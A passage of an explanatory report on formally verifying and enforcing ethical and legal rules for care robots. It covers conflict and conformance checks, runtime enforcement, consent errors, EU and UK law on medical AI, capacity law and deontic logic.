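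Rule4 as printed, however, contains no prohibition. The York translation adds the ban because it makes a waiting rule block its other events. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, a robot that called support early would not break Rule4. The expert therefore relaxed a deadline for helping a fallen person because of a ban that nobody had explicitly written. Before changing a design, a team should find out whether the rule was meant to forbid the action or only to require something else first.

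The robot's fall rule also contains a one-minute limit, yet the York conflict check found no conflict between the fall rule and Rule4, probably because it tests only whether something can still happen, and the user can always agree to another attempt. A conformance check is stricter because it covers every run of the design, including those in which the user doesn't agree.

In the design Getir Yaman and colleagues describe, the robot also opens the curtains after every fall, without checking whether the user is undressed. The rule that protects an undressed user's privacy applies only when someone asks for the curtains to be opened, and the tool reported that the design satisfies it. A user who falls while half-dressed could therefore be visible from the street.

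### What a check costs

FDR took 863 seconds to check the dressing robot's design against four of the five rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues ran it on a server with two processors and two terabytes of memory. Checking the firefighting drone's simpler design against two rules took 14 seconds. These times are acceptable for a check run before deployment, but the models were small, and the paper does not test how the time grows with larger ones.

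As in the pairwise rule checks, the numbers of possibilities multiply. Take an invented design with two state machines of 10 modes each, two timers that count up to 120 seconds, and three yes-or-no measures. The number of combinations is

10 × 10 × 120 × 120 × 2³ = 11,520,000

and each further yes-or-no measure doubles it. Engineers can reduce the number by simplifying the model. Getir Yaman and colleagues also suggest theorem proving, which reasons about all states at once instead of visiting them.

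The simpler the model, the less of the robot the proof covers. In the dressing robot's design, making a telephone call is a single operation with a deadline. The model requires connection and dialling to finish within that deadline, but it can't show that the telephone will meet it. Existing tools can automatically turn a checked RoboChart model into code, which removes one source of mistakes, but the telephone, motors and sensors still need their own tests.

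### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

Engineers can also monitor the finished robot and intervene when a rule applies. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a program that does this, SLEEC@run.time, described in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. Their scenario has nine rules for a humanoid robot that guides people with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre.

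The program works in five steps:

1. A monitor collects data from the robot's sensors and turns them into conditions, such as "the user is not exercising".
2. When a condition changes, the monitor alerts the enforcer.
3. The enforcer runs one step of an executable model of the rules, written as an Abstract State Machine, a formal notation for programs. The model evaluates all the rules together.
4. If a rule applies, the model returns an obligation, such as suspending the session and alerting a nurse.
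5. An executor translates the obligation into tasks, and the robot's own control software carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

When a visitor asks for a patient's medical data, the robot would normally share them, but if the patient has not consented or the visitor is not authorised, the robot is obliged to withhold the data and explain why. The enforcer depends on the robot to carry out this obligation because it does not directly control the robot's arms or screen. The robot must also reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing.

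To test the program, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions in the rules. A test program supplied these values in place of real perception and recorded the robot's responses instead of having it move. The test program ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with limited computing power, while the enforcement software ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi.

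The program produced the expected obligation in all 750 cases. The obligation arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the average delay, and passing messages and preparing data took most of the rest.

In a further 5,500 cases with artificial rule sets, the time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for a set about the size of the largest in the nine-system evaluation by Feng and colleagues. This is fast enough, since most care rules have deadlines of a minute or more.

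The measured delay ends when the obligation arrives, but the robot may still have to finish or safely stop its current task. ALMI's candidate design broke the fall rule at this stage by finishing its errand first. A test with simulated movement cannot show how long a robot holding a pan of boiling water needs before it can attend to someone on the floor.

The perfect score also has a narrower meaning than the paper's claim that the program is effective at enforcing ethical principles. The expected answers came from the same interpretation of the rules that the program uses, so the test shows that the program follows this interpretation. For some rules, the interpretation itself matters a great deal. One of the nine covers a patient who stops exercising:

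| Clause | Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | The user is not exercising | Show the next exercise after 1 minute |
| First exception | The user did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage the user |
| Second exception | The robot has already encouraged the user | Ask the user how to proceed |
| Third exception | The exercises have caused physical problems | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

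In SLEEC@run.time, an exception takes effect only if the conditions of all earlier exceptions also hold. A patient who completes every repetition and then develops a painful knee does not meet the first exception, so the robot shows the next exercise. In the York language, the last exception whose condition holds decides the outcome, so the robot would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid interrupting patients who merely lack motivation, and they write that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems. A clinician who approved the rule on paper could still easily expect the robot to alert the nurse.

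### A refusal that sounds like assent

All these methods take the values of measures as given. A conformance check treats *humanAssents* as true if the robot's software records it as true. Getir Yaman and colleagues note that a robot can determine some measures, such as temperature, with high certainty, but has to infer others. It might infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. It also has to infer assent from speech.

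This example uses invented numbers to calculate the effect of errors. Suppose a robot proven to conform to the fall rule detects 1,000 falls in which the user is conscious and answers its question. The user refuses help in 300 of them. The speech recogniser mistakes 5% of refusals for assent and 2% of assents for refusal.

| What the user said | Robot hears a refusal | Robot hears assent |
|---|---|---|
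| No (300 users) | 285 | 15 |
| Yes (700 users) | 14 | 686 |

The number of refusals that the robot overrides is

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 15

so one refusal in 20 leads to an unwanted call. None of these 15 calls breaks the rule as the proof understands it, because *humanAssents* was true each time. Another 14 people asked for help and the robot had no duty to call anyone.

The robot could ask twice and call only if it hears "yes" both times. If the errors are independent, it would override fewer than one of the 300 refusals (300 × 0.05² = 0.75). But the number of people who want help and are misheard would double to about 28, since 700 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 27.7. Stakeholders have to decide which mistake is worse. The errors may not be independent, because someone with slurred speech will probably be misheard again.

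ALMI's repaired rule adds a second measure, *userResponsive*, which can also be wrong. If a person refuses too quietly for the microphone to pick up, they appear unresponsive, and the rule then requires the robot to call.

Researchers have begun to include such errors in the proofs. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of methods that calculate the probability of a system's behaviours, describes a framework that adds the uncertainty of deep-learning perception to the verification of a whole system. The framework has been applied to mobile robots and to a system that monitors drivers' attention.

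*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) divides a task into environmental conditions, tests the perception software on recorded data for each, and bounds the system's error probability however the conditions vary. The case studies are an aircraft on a taxiway and a simulated model car. For speech in a kitchen, the conditions might be a quiet room and a running extractor fan. If the recogniser misrecognised 2% of refusals in the quiet room but 20% with the fan on (again invented figures), the only safe bound for a user who might have the fan on would be 20%.

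*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives each probability a range instead of a single value, so the proof can allow for the worst case. The paper tests this method on automatic braking in a driving simulator.

These methods would suit a care robot well because they would replace the claim "the robot respects refusals" with "the robot respects at least this share of refusals". But none of these studies applied them to consent. The result would also depend on whose voices were in the test data. A bound calculated from healthy adults speaking clearly would not cover someone with dementia lying face down on a carpet. Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the SLEEC language, which would let stakeholders state how many mistakes they will accept.

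### What ALMI's guardrail changes

The guardrail that Calinescu and colleagues describe for ALMI's repaired fall rule gives a smoke alarm priority over a refusal, although the checked rules contain no such priority. It also omits the rule's condition about responsiveness and its one-minute limit. The guardrail and the rules therefore give different instructions:

| Situation | Rules after repair | Guardrail as described |
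|---|---|---|
| A conscious user refuses, no smoke alarm | No call for 1 minute, then a call is allowed | No call until the user assents |
| The user is unresponsive, no smoke alarm | Call within 4 minutes | No call, because nobody has assented |
| A conscious user refuses just as the smoke alarm sounds | Wait 1 minute, then call by minute 2 | A call is allowed at once |

The priority is sensible, but a robot that called immediately in the third situation would break the repaired fall rule. A conformance check that included the guardrail would report this as a violation.

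A proof about the design without its guardrail does not apply to the robot with it. The guardrail prevents some actions, so the robot's runs differ from those FDR examined. In the second situation, for example, a design that had passed the check would fail after the engineers added the guardrail, because the guardrail would block a call that the rule requires.

To make the proof apply to the robot, the team would have to include the guardrail in the RoboChart model, write the priority into the rules, and rerun the conflict and conformance checks. Writing down the priority would also let stakeholders object to it, since a false alarm would cancel a refusal too.

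Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail informally and report no tests of it, so a finished version could follow the rules more closely. SLEEC@run.time reduces the risk of a mismatch with the rules because the robot runs the formal model that the team has validated.

### Components that learn and rules that change

Many care robots will contain software that learns from examples. Calinescu and colleagues propose labelling situations in ALMI's training data, such as falls with and without assent, as obeying or violating the rules. This should help the robot recognise the distinctions that matter, but good performance on examples does not prove that it will always recognise them. This is one reason to add guardrails, which don't depend on what the robot has learned. Getir Yaman and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify a system before deployment if it keeps learning afterwards,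 and they list checks on its decisions during operation as future work.

Rules may also have to change once the robot meets its user. If the team represents a change as a new value of a measure, the conformance proof still holds, because it covers every value that the model allows. For example, a patient can withdraw consent to video calls by changing a stored setting. A new rule, however, may conflict with the old ones, and the design may not conform to it, so the team has to repeat both checks.

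SLEEC@run.time makes the technical part of such a change easy, because an administrator can upload a new model of the rules while the robot is running. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that these updates could adapt a robot to individual users, and that a later version could let the user negotiate an obligation with the robot. In their process, the team validates the new model before uploading it, mainly by simulating it with random inputs and looking for typical errors and forbidden combinations, such as orders to open and close the same door. Random simulation can miss a rare combination that an exhaustive search would find.

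*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson and Salas-Damian, 2025) presents a planning method in which the norms that guide an AI system can change over time. Olson and Salas-Damian describe the result as "adaptive guard rails". A care robot of this kind could respond to a household's customs without waiting for an engineer, but its norms could then differ from the ones that stakeholders agreed and software checked. Calinescu and colleagues list adapting to new norms while keeping the original guarantees as an open challenge.

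Adapting a robot's route is easier than adapting its rules. The planner in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* estimates where the user will move next and changes the robot's path to suit, but not the purpose of the journey.

Engineers also have to decide how long a user's consent remains valid. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, whereas a robot reads its sensors many times a second. Asking about every action would exhaust the user, but if the robot waits a month to ask again, it may act against the user's current wishes.

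### Trials with people

None of these studies reports a test with real patients. The dressing robot's failure and ALMI's both occurred in RoboChart models. The demonstration of ALMI on a physical robot used a simulated fall.

De Sanctis and colleagues also tried their program on ARI, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics, using the rule about a patient who stops exercising. The robot displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed, as the rule required. The program can therefore control a real machine, but the ARI version does not yet implement time limits, so it could not have enforced ALMI's fall rule, which depends on them. The four experts who reviewed the nine rules were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods.

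Homes are also less predictable than test settings. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) describes them as messy places where people move unpredictably and furniture gets rearranged. A trial in a home could measure what none of these tests has measured, such as how often the robot's record of assent matches what the person meant, and how long the robot takes to stop what it is doing and respond to a fall.

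## What medical and AI law asks for

Even after a successful home trial, a company that wants to sell a care robot in the European Union must show that the robot complies with two main laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers products that their makers intend for medical purposes, such as monitoring a disease or compensating for a disability. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Neither law prescribes a way of finding conflicts between a robot's rules. Mirani points out in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* that providers of high-risk systems must supply evidence of compliance, but that the AI Act does not explain how they should check it. A company may therefore offer a conflict report or a proof of consistency, though how well either one shows compliance depends on the duty in question.

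### Which rules apply, and from when

The high-risk duties of the AI Act do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There are now two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as emotion recognition.
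- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I. The Medical Device Regulation is one of these laws.

A medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to cover the vast majority of AI-enabled devices (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). The main exceptions are some Class I (lowest-risk) devices, which makers can certify themselves. The device rules already apply, so the 2028 date affects only what the AI Act adds to them.

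Industry bodies had wanted medical devices to follow the device rules alone. MedTech Europe, a trade association, reported in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. The difference matters for care robots because a robot can be a medical device, a machine or both, depending largely on the purpose its maker declares. Here is how the four medical systems would probably fare if someone sold them in their present form:

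| System | Probable legal status | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Body Sensor Network | Medical device, since it monitors vital signs | 2 August 2028 |
| DAISY | Medical device, and also an emergency triage system under Annex III | Unclear |
| Dressing robot | Medical device or machine; its distress detector may be an emotion-recognition system under Annex III | 2 August 2028 as a device; 2 December 2027 for the detector |
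| ALMI | Medical device if sold to compensate for a disability, otherwise a machine | 2 August 2028 if it needs a notified body; as a machine, similar duties by the same date under machinery law |

DAISY's starting date is unclear because the system fits both lists. The Omnibus requires such a system to follow the device assessment procedure but does not specify which starting date applies. A cautious supplier would plan to comply by December 2027.

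Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. A dressing robot that opens the curtains when it detects that a user is highly distressed therefore needs the extra rule that Townsend and colleagues foresaw in 2022.

A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the starting date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This could discourage repairs, because a maker that finds a dangerous conflict in 2029 might hesitate to rewrite the system's rules if the rewrite could count as a significant change.

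The law may also change again before 2028. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit where device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal would revise the device rules. According to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several national delegations support limiting the AI Act's application to medical devices. According to the same document, as of June the European Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027.

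The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. According to Calinescu and colleagues, it applies existing healthcare, consumer and data protection laws to AI systems, with guidance from bodies such as the Care Quality Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern medical devices in Great Britain. A care robot sold in both London and Barcelona would need two legal analyses, and possibly two sets of rules.

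### What a rule check contributes to each duty

| Duty | What the maker must do | What a rule check can add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life | Situations in which rules clash or allow a named harm | How likely and how severe each harm is |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it | Proof that no rule forbids an override | Whether a carer would notice the need for one |
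| Technical documentation | Record the design, its assumptions, trade-offs and tests | The rules, the reported conflicts and the repairs | The reasons for each repair, unless someone writes them down |
| Conformity assessment | Pass the device procedure, with the AI Act's requirements included | Evidence for one part of the file | Whether the whole product complies |

A conflict report may be more useful here than a proof that the final rules are consistent, because the proof leaves out what the team gave up to reach consistency. The AI Act requires the documentation to cover key design choices and the trade-offs a maker accepted to comply. Resolving ALMI's clash between a refusal of help and a smoke alarm involves such a trade-off. If the report includes the two rules, the situation and the chosen repair, an assessor can question that choice.

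The published rule sets lack a check for human oversight. Stakeholders could list as a purpose that a carer can always stop the robot or make it call for help, then check whether the rules ever forbid this. ALMI's ban on emergency calls is worth checking this way because R3, as written, forbids the robot to call an ambulance during the ban even if a visiting nurse tells it to.

The duties continue after sale, when makers have to monitor how their products perform. Mirani extended FRET, the NASA tool for structured requirements, with a monitor that could help. The monitor uses sensor data to work out which actions the rules require, and raises a warning if the robot does not take one of them. It would detect a failure to call support, but it does not handle deadlines yet, so it could not distinguish a call after three minutes from one that came too late. Because it checks for missing actions,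 it would detect a forbidden call only if the robot also reported each time it refrained from calling.

Medical devices are assessed against AI requirements as part of the ordinary device procedure. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, stresses that the Omnibus leaves this integrated procedure in place. The consultancy OpenRegulatory, explaining official guidance in *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), says makers may put device and AI controls into one quality system and one technical file if they cover both in full. Notified bodies already approved under device law must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the Omnibus taking effect, by late January 2028.

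The assessors will need a wide range of skills. The Omnibus has separate codes for the kinds of technology for which a body can seek designation, including symbolic AI, sound and images. ALMI could involve all three, since it has formal rules, a speech recogniser and a camera. An expert in speech recognition may not know whether a satisfiability proof covers situational conflicts.

Meeting a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, can create a legal presumption that a product complies with the requirements the standard covers. Delays in writing these standards are one of the official reasons for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. A proof of consistency does not create this presumption, so until a recognised standard includes consistency checking, a manufacturer has to persuade the assessor that it is relevant. The four medical systems are still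 prototypes, so their developers have not yet needed certification to sell them.

### Refusal by a fallen adult

A closer look at one legal question shows how much the rules can leave out. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions for people aged 16 and over who may be unable to decide for themselves. Everyone starts with a presumption of capacity. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision, at a particular time, if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to do at least one of four things:

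1. understand the relevant information;
2. retain it long enough to decide;
3. use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
4. communicate the decision by any means.

An unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. If a person lacks capacity, others must act in their best interests.

ALMI's repaired fall rule has only two measures for all this, *userResponsive* and *humanAssents*. Compare four people on the kitchen floor:

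| Fallen user | Robot's record | Repaired ALMI rule | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the risk and refuses | Responsive, no assent | No call for 1 minute | The refusal stands, even if it is unwise |
| Refuses, but is badly confused after hitting her head | Responsive, no assent | No call for 1 minute | She may lack capacity, and a call may be in her best interests |
| Says "yes" to every question without following any | Responsive, assent | Call within 4 minutes | The "yes" may not be a valid decision, but a call is probably in his best interests |
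| Cannot speak since an old stroke, and shakes his head | Unresponsive, if the robot only listens | Call within 4 minutes | He may have capacity and may have refused |

The robot records the same information for the person who understands the risk and the person with the head injury, so the rule must treat them alike, although the law may treat them differently.

Adding a single measure called *hasCapacity* would give the rule the right vocabulary but would hide the difficult part. Suppose an engineer defines its opposite like this:

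lacksCapacity = impaired ∧ (¬understands ∨ ¬retains ∨ ¬weighs ∨ ¬communicates)

The formula uses "and" where the Act says "because of". If a robot asks its question in English to a woman who has mild dementia and speaks only Polish, the formula classifies her as lacking capacity, because she has an impairment and does not understand the question. Under the Act, her dementia has to be the reason she does not understand. Here the reason is that the robot spoke English, and the practicable step is to ask her in Polish.

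Refusing a call for an ambulance also differs from refusing treatment. The crew can talk to the patient and make its own assessment when it arrives, so an unwanted call need not lead to unwanted treatment. But the call may disclose health information. Data-protection law allows such disclosure to protect someone's vital interests only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so a caller who relies on that ground has to consider the patient's capacity before the crew arrives. Other grounds, such as the provision of healthcare, may apply, and a lawyer would need to decide which one fits.

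### Writing a better rule

A better rule would avoid making the robot the judge of capacity. It would act on a refusal, treat silence as a reason to call, and pass doubtful cases to a person. This is one attempt, which nobody has tested:

```
M1  when HumanOnFloor then AskAboutHelp within 1 minute
M2  when AskAboutHelp then AnswerRecorded within 1 minute
M3  when AnswerRecorded then CallAmbulance within 2 minutes
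    unless helpRefused then not CallAmbulance within 10 minutes
    unless (helpRefused and capacityDoubtful)
    then ConnectResponder within 1 minute
M4  when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallFireService within 2 minutes
```

The robot issues *AnswerRecorded* when the user replies or after a minute of silence, and silence leaves *helpRefused* false. The robot therefore calls an ambulance for an unconscious person within four minutes of the fall report, as the original rule required. Waiting for the answer avoids a problem in the repair that the University of Toronto collection prints for ALMI, where the robot reads *humanAssents* at the moment it asks about calling for help, before the user could have answered.

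*capacityDoubtful* starts as false, in line with the presumption of capacity. It becomes true only on evidence such as the user giving contradictory answers or being unable to say where they are. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor the refusal is enough by itself. When the measure is true, the robot connects a trained responder, who talks to the user and decides what to do. A false alarm leads to an unwanted conversation for a capable user, which is less serious than overriding the refusal outright.

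The rules also separate two kinds of call. ALMI uses *CallEmergencySupport* for both falls and fires, so a person who declines medical help also blocks the call about the smoke. Someone who says "I don't need an ambulance" is probably not refusing a call to the fire service. If *CallAmbulance* and *CallFireService* are different events, M3 and M4 no longer conflict, and the refusal does not have to be shortened to one minute. The separation is not perfect, because firefighters who enter the kitchen will find the person on the floor and can ask whether they want medical help.

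M3 still contains a conflict, which a person can find by hand. Suppose the user refuses at minute 0 and stops responding at minute 3, and the fall detector reports again. The robot must ask by minute 4, record the silence by minute 5 and call an ambulance by minute 7, but the earlier refusal forbids the call until minute 10.

A ban shorter than two minutes would remove this clash, because it would always end before a later call was due, but it would give a capable person very little protection. In law, a refusal can stop being valid at any moment, because the person may change their mind or lose capacity, whereas a prohibition in the SLEEC language runs for a fixed time. The best compromise is probably a short ban in the rules plus runtime software that holds back the call while a capable user keeps refusing, but the proof about the rules would not cover that software.

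ALMI's potential users were in Barcelona, where the Mental Capacity Act does not apply, so a Spanish lawyer would have to review M3 from the beginning.

### Terms that a measure cannot settle

Capacity is hard to encode partly because the Act leaves room for judgement. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture", meaning that a term has clear cases, but whether it applies to unforeseen ones stays open until someone has to decide. Legislators often explain such terms, like "reasonable", with others of the same kind. For example, a part of the Omnibus on AI-generated intimate images requires safeguards to be "reasonable and adequate", and they count as adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the risk.

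"Best interests" is even harder to reduce to a true-or-false value. Under the Mental Capacity Act, the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether they may regain capacity. The decision-maker must also consult carers and others with an interest in the person's welfare, where practicable. A measure called *inBestInterests* would record only the outcome. Two carers could both set it to true for opposite reasons, and a court could not later tell from the rule how much weight they had given to the patient's dislike of hospitals.

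Legal exceptions cause a similar difficulty. A SLEEC rule lists all its exceptions, called defeaters, and when none applies, the main duty holds. In a case legislators didn't foresee, a judge can read a new exception into a statute or interpret a duty narrowly, but software would keep applying the SLEEC rule as written until someone changed it.

The usual reply is that a robot has to act on some interpretation anyway, and if nobody writes it down, it will be hidden in thresholds and training data. A formal rule at least makes it visible. A lawyer who has never written a program can read R3 and ask why a refusal lasts four minutes, or why the robot treats silence as a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues also hope that applying legal and ethical frameworks to particular systems will reveal gaps and loopholes in the frameworks.

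This is a strong reply. The criticisms of ALMI's measures above were possible only because the rules are public and precise. But it works only if someone with legal training reads the definitions of the measures as well as the rules. The word *humanAssents* looks harmless in a rule because the legal mistake is in what the software accepts as assent.

### Data contracts, and two laws that defer to each other

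Formalisation works best where the law refers to documents, named parties and periods counted in days. For example, if a hospital pays a cloud company to store readings from its Body Sensor Network, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a contract between them for processing personal data. The contract must cover, among other things, whose instructions the company follows and what happens to the data when the service ends. Software can check many of these terms without judging anyone's state of mind.

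Suppose the contract gives the company 30 days to delete the hospital's records after the service ends. The AI Act will require makers and users of high-risk systems to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and the logs may contain patient data. Written as rules, with six months taken as 180 days, the two duties are:

```
D1  when ServiceEnds then DeleteRecords within 30 days
D2  when LogCreated then not DeleteRecords within 180 days
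```

If the network creates a log on day 0 and the service ends on day 100, D1 requires deletion by day 130, but D2 forbids it until day 180. A checker would report this conflict immediately, and the drafters could correct the clause before the contract is signed.

The laws behind the contract already contain exceptions for such cases, but each gives way to the other. Under the GDPR, the company must delete the data unless other law requires storage. Under the AI Act, the logs must stay for six months unless other law provides otherwise, data-protection law in particular. Let *d* mean that the law requires deletion and *s* that it requires storage:

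¬*s* → *d*

¬*d* → *s*

Both formulas are equivalent to *d* ∨ *s*. A solver can satisfy them by making *s* true and *d* false, or the reverse, so it reports no conflict and gives no reason to prefer either result. A lawyer would probably conclude that the logs should be kept, because the AI Act imposes a specific storage duty and the GDPR's deletion clause expressly allows exceptions for such duties. The lawyer reaches this conclusion by reading the two laws together and considering the purpose of each. An engineer can then add it to D1 as an exception.

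Lawyers also use general principles to resolve conflicts between laws. For instance, a specific provision usually prevails over a general one, and EU law prevails over conflicting national law. A solver applies these priorities only if someone writes them into the rules. Otherwise, it may report a conflict that no court would recognise.

A rule may be reported as redundant because another rule, based on a separate law, requires the same action. If the team deletes the first rule and legislators later repeal the law behind the second, the team may delete the second as well. The robot would then lose a protection that the first law still requires. This could easily happen in the coming years, since the EU is deciding which AI Act duties to limit for medical devices. The team should therefore record each rule's legal source and keep any rule that has its own source, even if it is logically redundant.

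### A place in an assurance case

Engineers in safety-critical industries often present their evidence as an assurance case, an argument that divides a claim about a system into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It also states the assumptions on which the evidence depends. The format suits a consistency result because the maker must say which claim the result supports.

For the fall rules above, the top claim might be that the robot handles a refusal of help lawfully. A solver cannot support that claim directly. It can support the smaller claim that the robot's duties after a fall never contradict each other, and the entry in the assurance case might look like this:

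| Part of the entry | Content for rules M1 to M4 |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a fall, the robot can always meet all its duties about calling for help |
| Evidence | The solver's output, with the versions of the rules and the program |
| Finding | One conflict, when a user refuses and then stops responding |
| Decision | Shorten the ban; enforce a continuing refusal at run time |
| Assumption | The fall detector reports again if the user's condition changes |
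| Outside this evidence | Whether *helpRefused* and *capacityDoubtful* are accurate, and whether M3 states the law correctly |

The last row shows an assessor what else to request. Recordings of older people speaking while on the floor could support the claim about *helpRefused*, and a signed legal opinion could support the reading of the Mental Capacity Act. If the opinion were wrong, the solver's result would still be true, but the top claim would fail.

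An assurance case can mislead readers who count the items of evidence instead of following the argument, because ten proofs about the same rules do not make up for a missing legal opinion. The entry also has to change when the product does. For example, shortening the ban in M3 makes the recorded output out of date.

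## Arguments about contested values

An assurance case can record that a team shortened a ban or added an exception, but it cannot establish that the team was right to do so. That depends partly on why the rules conflicted, which a conflict report does not show.

### Three causes behind the same report

Suppose three teams each write this pair of invented rules for a care robot:

```
G1  when HumanOnFloor then CallDaughter within 4 minutes
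G2  when HumanOnFloor then not CallDaughter within 10 minutes
```

A solver gives all three teams the same proof that every fall leads to a violation. But the teams have different problems:

- In the first team, the author of G2 was thinking of a video call, which would show the user lying on the floor, and has no objection to a voice call. The conflict is a slip in wording.
- In the second team, everyone thinks that the daughter should hear about a fall quickly. Everyone also thinks that the user should have time to get up and compose herself first. Two duties clash, and the whole team accepts both.
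- In the third team, a carer wrote G1 and the user's advocate wrote G2. The advocate believes that an adult's falls are her own business and would delete G1 altogether. They disagree about what matters.

Logic can settle the first case. Giving the video call its own name removes the conflict without anyone losing anything. Most of the conflicts in the York experts' dressing-robot rules were of this kind.

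In the second case, the solver can narrow the options by confirming that the robot could wait three minutes and call by minute 4, or wait ten minutes and call by minute 15. It cannot determine which is better, but people who accept both aims will probably find a compromise.

In the third case, the solver can show only that the two rules conflict. Any consistent version of the rules will favour the carer or the advocate, and they will still disagree after the check passes. If nobody had invited the advocate, nobody would have written G2, and the software would have reported no conflict.

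A team can often distinguish a clash of duties from a disagreement about values by asking each stakeholder whether they would keep both rules if the robot could obey both. Everyone in the second team would say yes, but the advocate in the third team would say no.

### Making principles more specific

Townsend and colleagues derive rules using a method that draws on the philosopher Henry Richardson, who argues that people can resolve many moral conflicts through specification, which means spelling out a general norm until it is clear what it requires in the cases at hand. For example, "respect people's refusals" might become "respect the refusal of a person who understands the risk, unless somebody else is in danger". The more specific norm keeps the original principle but no longer conflicts with a duty to report a fire in a block of flats.

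The main alternative is balancing, in which people weigh the conflicting duties against each other in each case. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) quotes Richardson's complaint about the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of balancing by intuition. A carer who just feels that safety weighs more today cannot explain why to the patient, whereas a patient can read a specified rule, question it, and expect it to apply to the next patient too.

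Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook, which made autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice the best-known principles in bioethics, changed in a similar way. According to Furlan, the early editions relied on balancing the principles against each other, while later ones make the principles more specific and use balancing only for the conflicts that remain.

Specification suits software well because adding a defeater to a SLEEC rule is a way of specifying it. A conflict checker helps by finding where the specification is unfinished.

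The difficulty is that people can resolve the same conflict in opposite ways by making the rules more specific, as two panels could with the curtain rule. Furlan raises a similar problem for Beauchamp, who supports his principles by their fit with considered judgements, which are impartial and competent judgements that a person would apply to all similar cases. Furlan objects that Kant's categorical imperative and the utilitarian claim about happiness also pass this test.

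Ranking the principles in advance would produce a definite answer, but bioethicists rank them differently, so a team that adopts a ranking takes a side in their disagreement. Furlan's examples include Tristram Engelhardt, who puts autonomy above beneficence, and Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser, who put nonmaleficence above their other principles. If a user on the floor refuses help, a robot built on Engelhardt's ranking would respect the refusal, while one built on the other ranking might call for help anyway if its makers think that leaving the user there counts as harm.

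Townsend and colleagues accept much of this. They write that applying a principle always involves judgement and may lead people to revise the principle, and they expect some deep conflicts to remain. De Sanctis and colleagues, however, who follow the same process for their rehabilitation robot, write that the resulting rules are "consistent and conflict-free" because the process continues until the participants resolve every conflict. But in practice the participants stop when they no longer notice any conflicts. In the nine-system evaluation, LEGOS-SLEEC found 20 situational conflicts in rules that stakeholders had already reviewed by hand.

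### Conflicts that remain

Some philosophers think that no amount of specification will remove every conflict, because some moral dilemmas are genuine. A son who promised his mother never to call an ambulance, and then calls one, may have done the right thing and still owe her an apology. Furlan explains this with the idea of a pro tanto duty, one that holds "as far as this goes". Such a duty still counts when a stronger one outweighs it, even though it doesn't decide what the person should do.

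In 1973 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, should leave room for such conflicts. Standard deontic logic does not. If O(*A*) means that *A* ought to happen, the trouble arises like this:

1. O(call), because the user is hurt.
2. O(¬call), because the user refuses help.
3. O(call ∧ ¬call), because separate duties combine into one.
4. O(*anything*), because everything follows from a contradiction.

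By step 4, the robot also has a duty to pour the pasta down the sink. Van Fraassen restricted step 3 so that duties combine only when somebody could fulfil them together. The duty to call and the duty not to call then both remain, and nothing absurd follows.

The restricted logic still allows useful conclusions. Suppose the robot ought either to call or to fetch a neighbour, and also ought not to call. It can fulfil both duties together, so it ought to fetch the neighbour.

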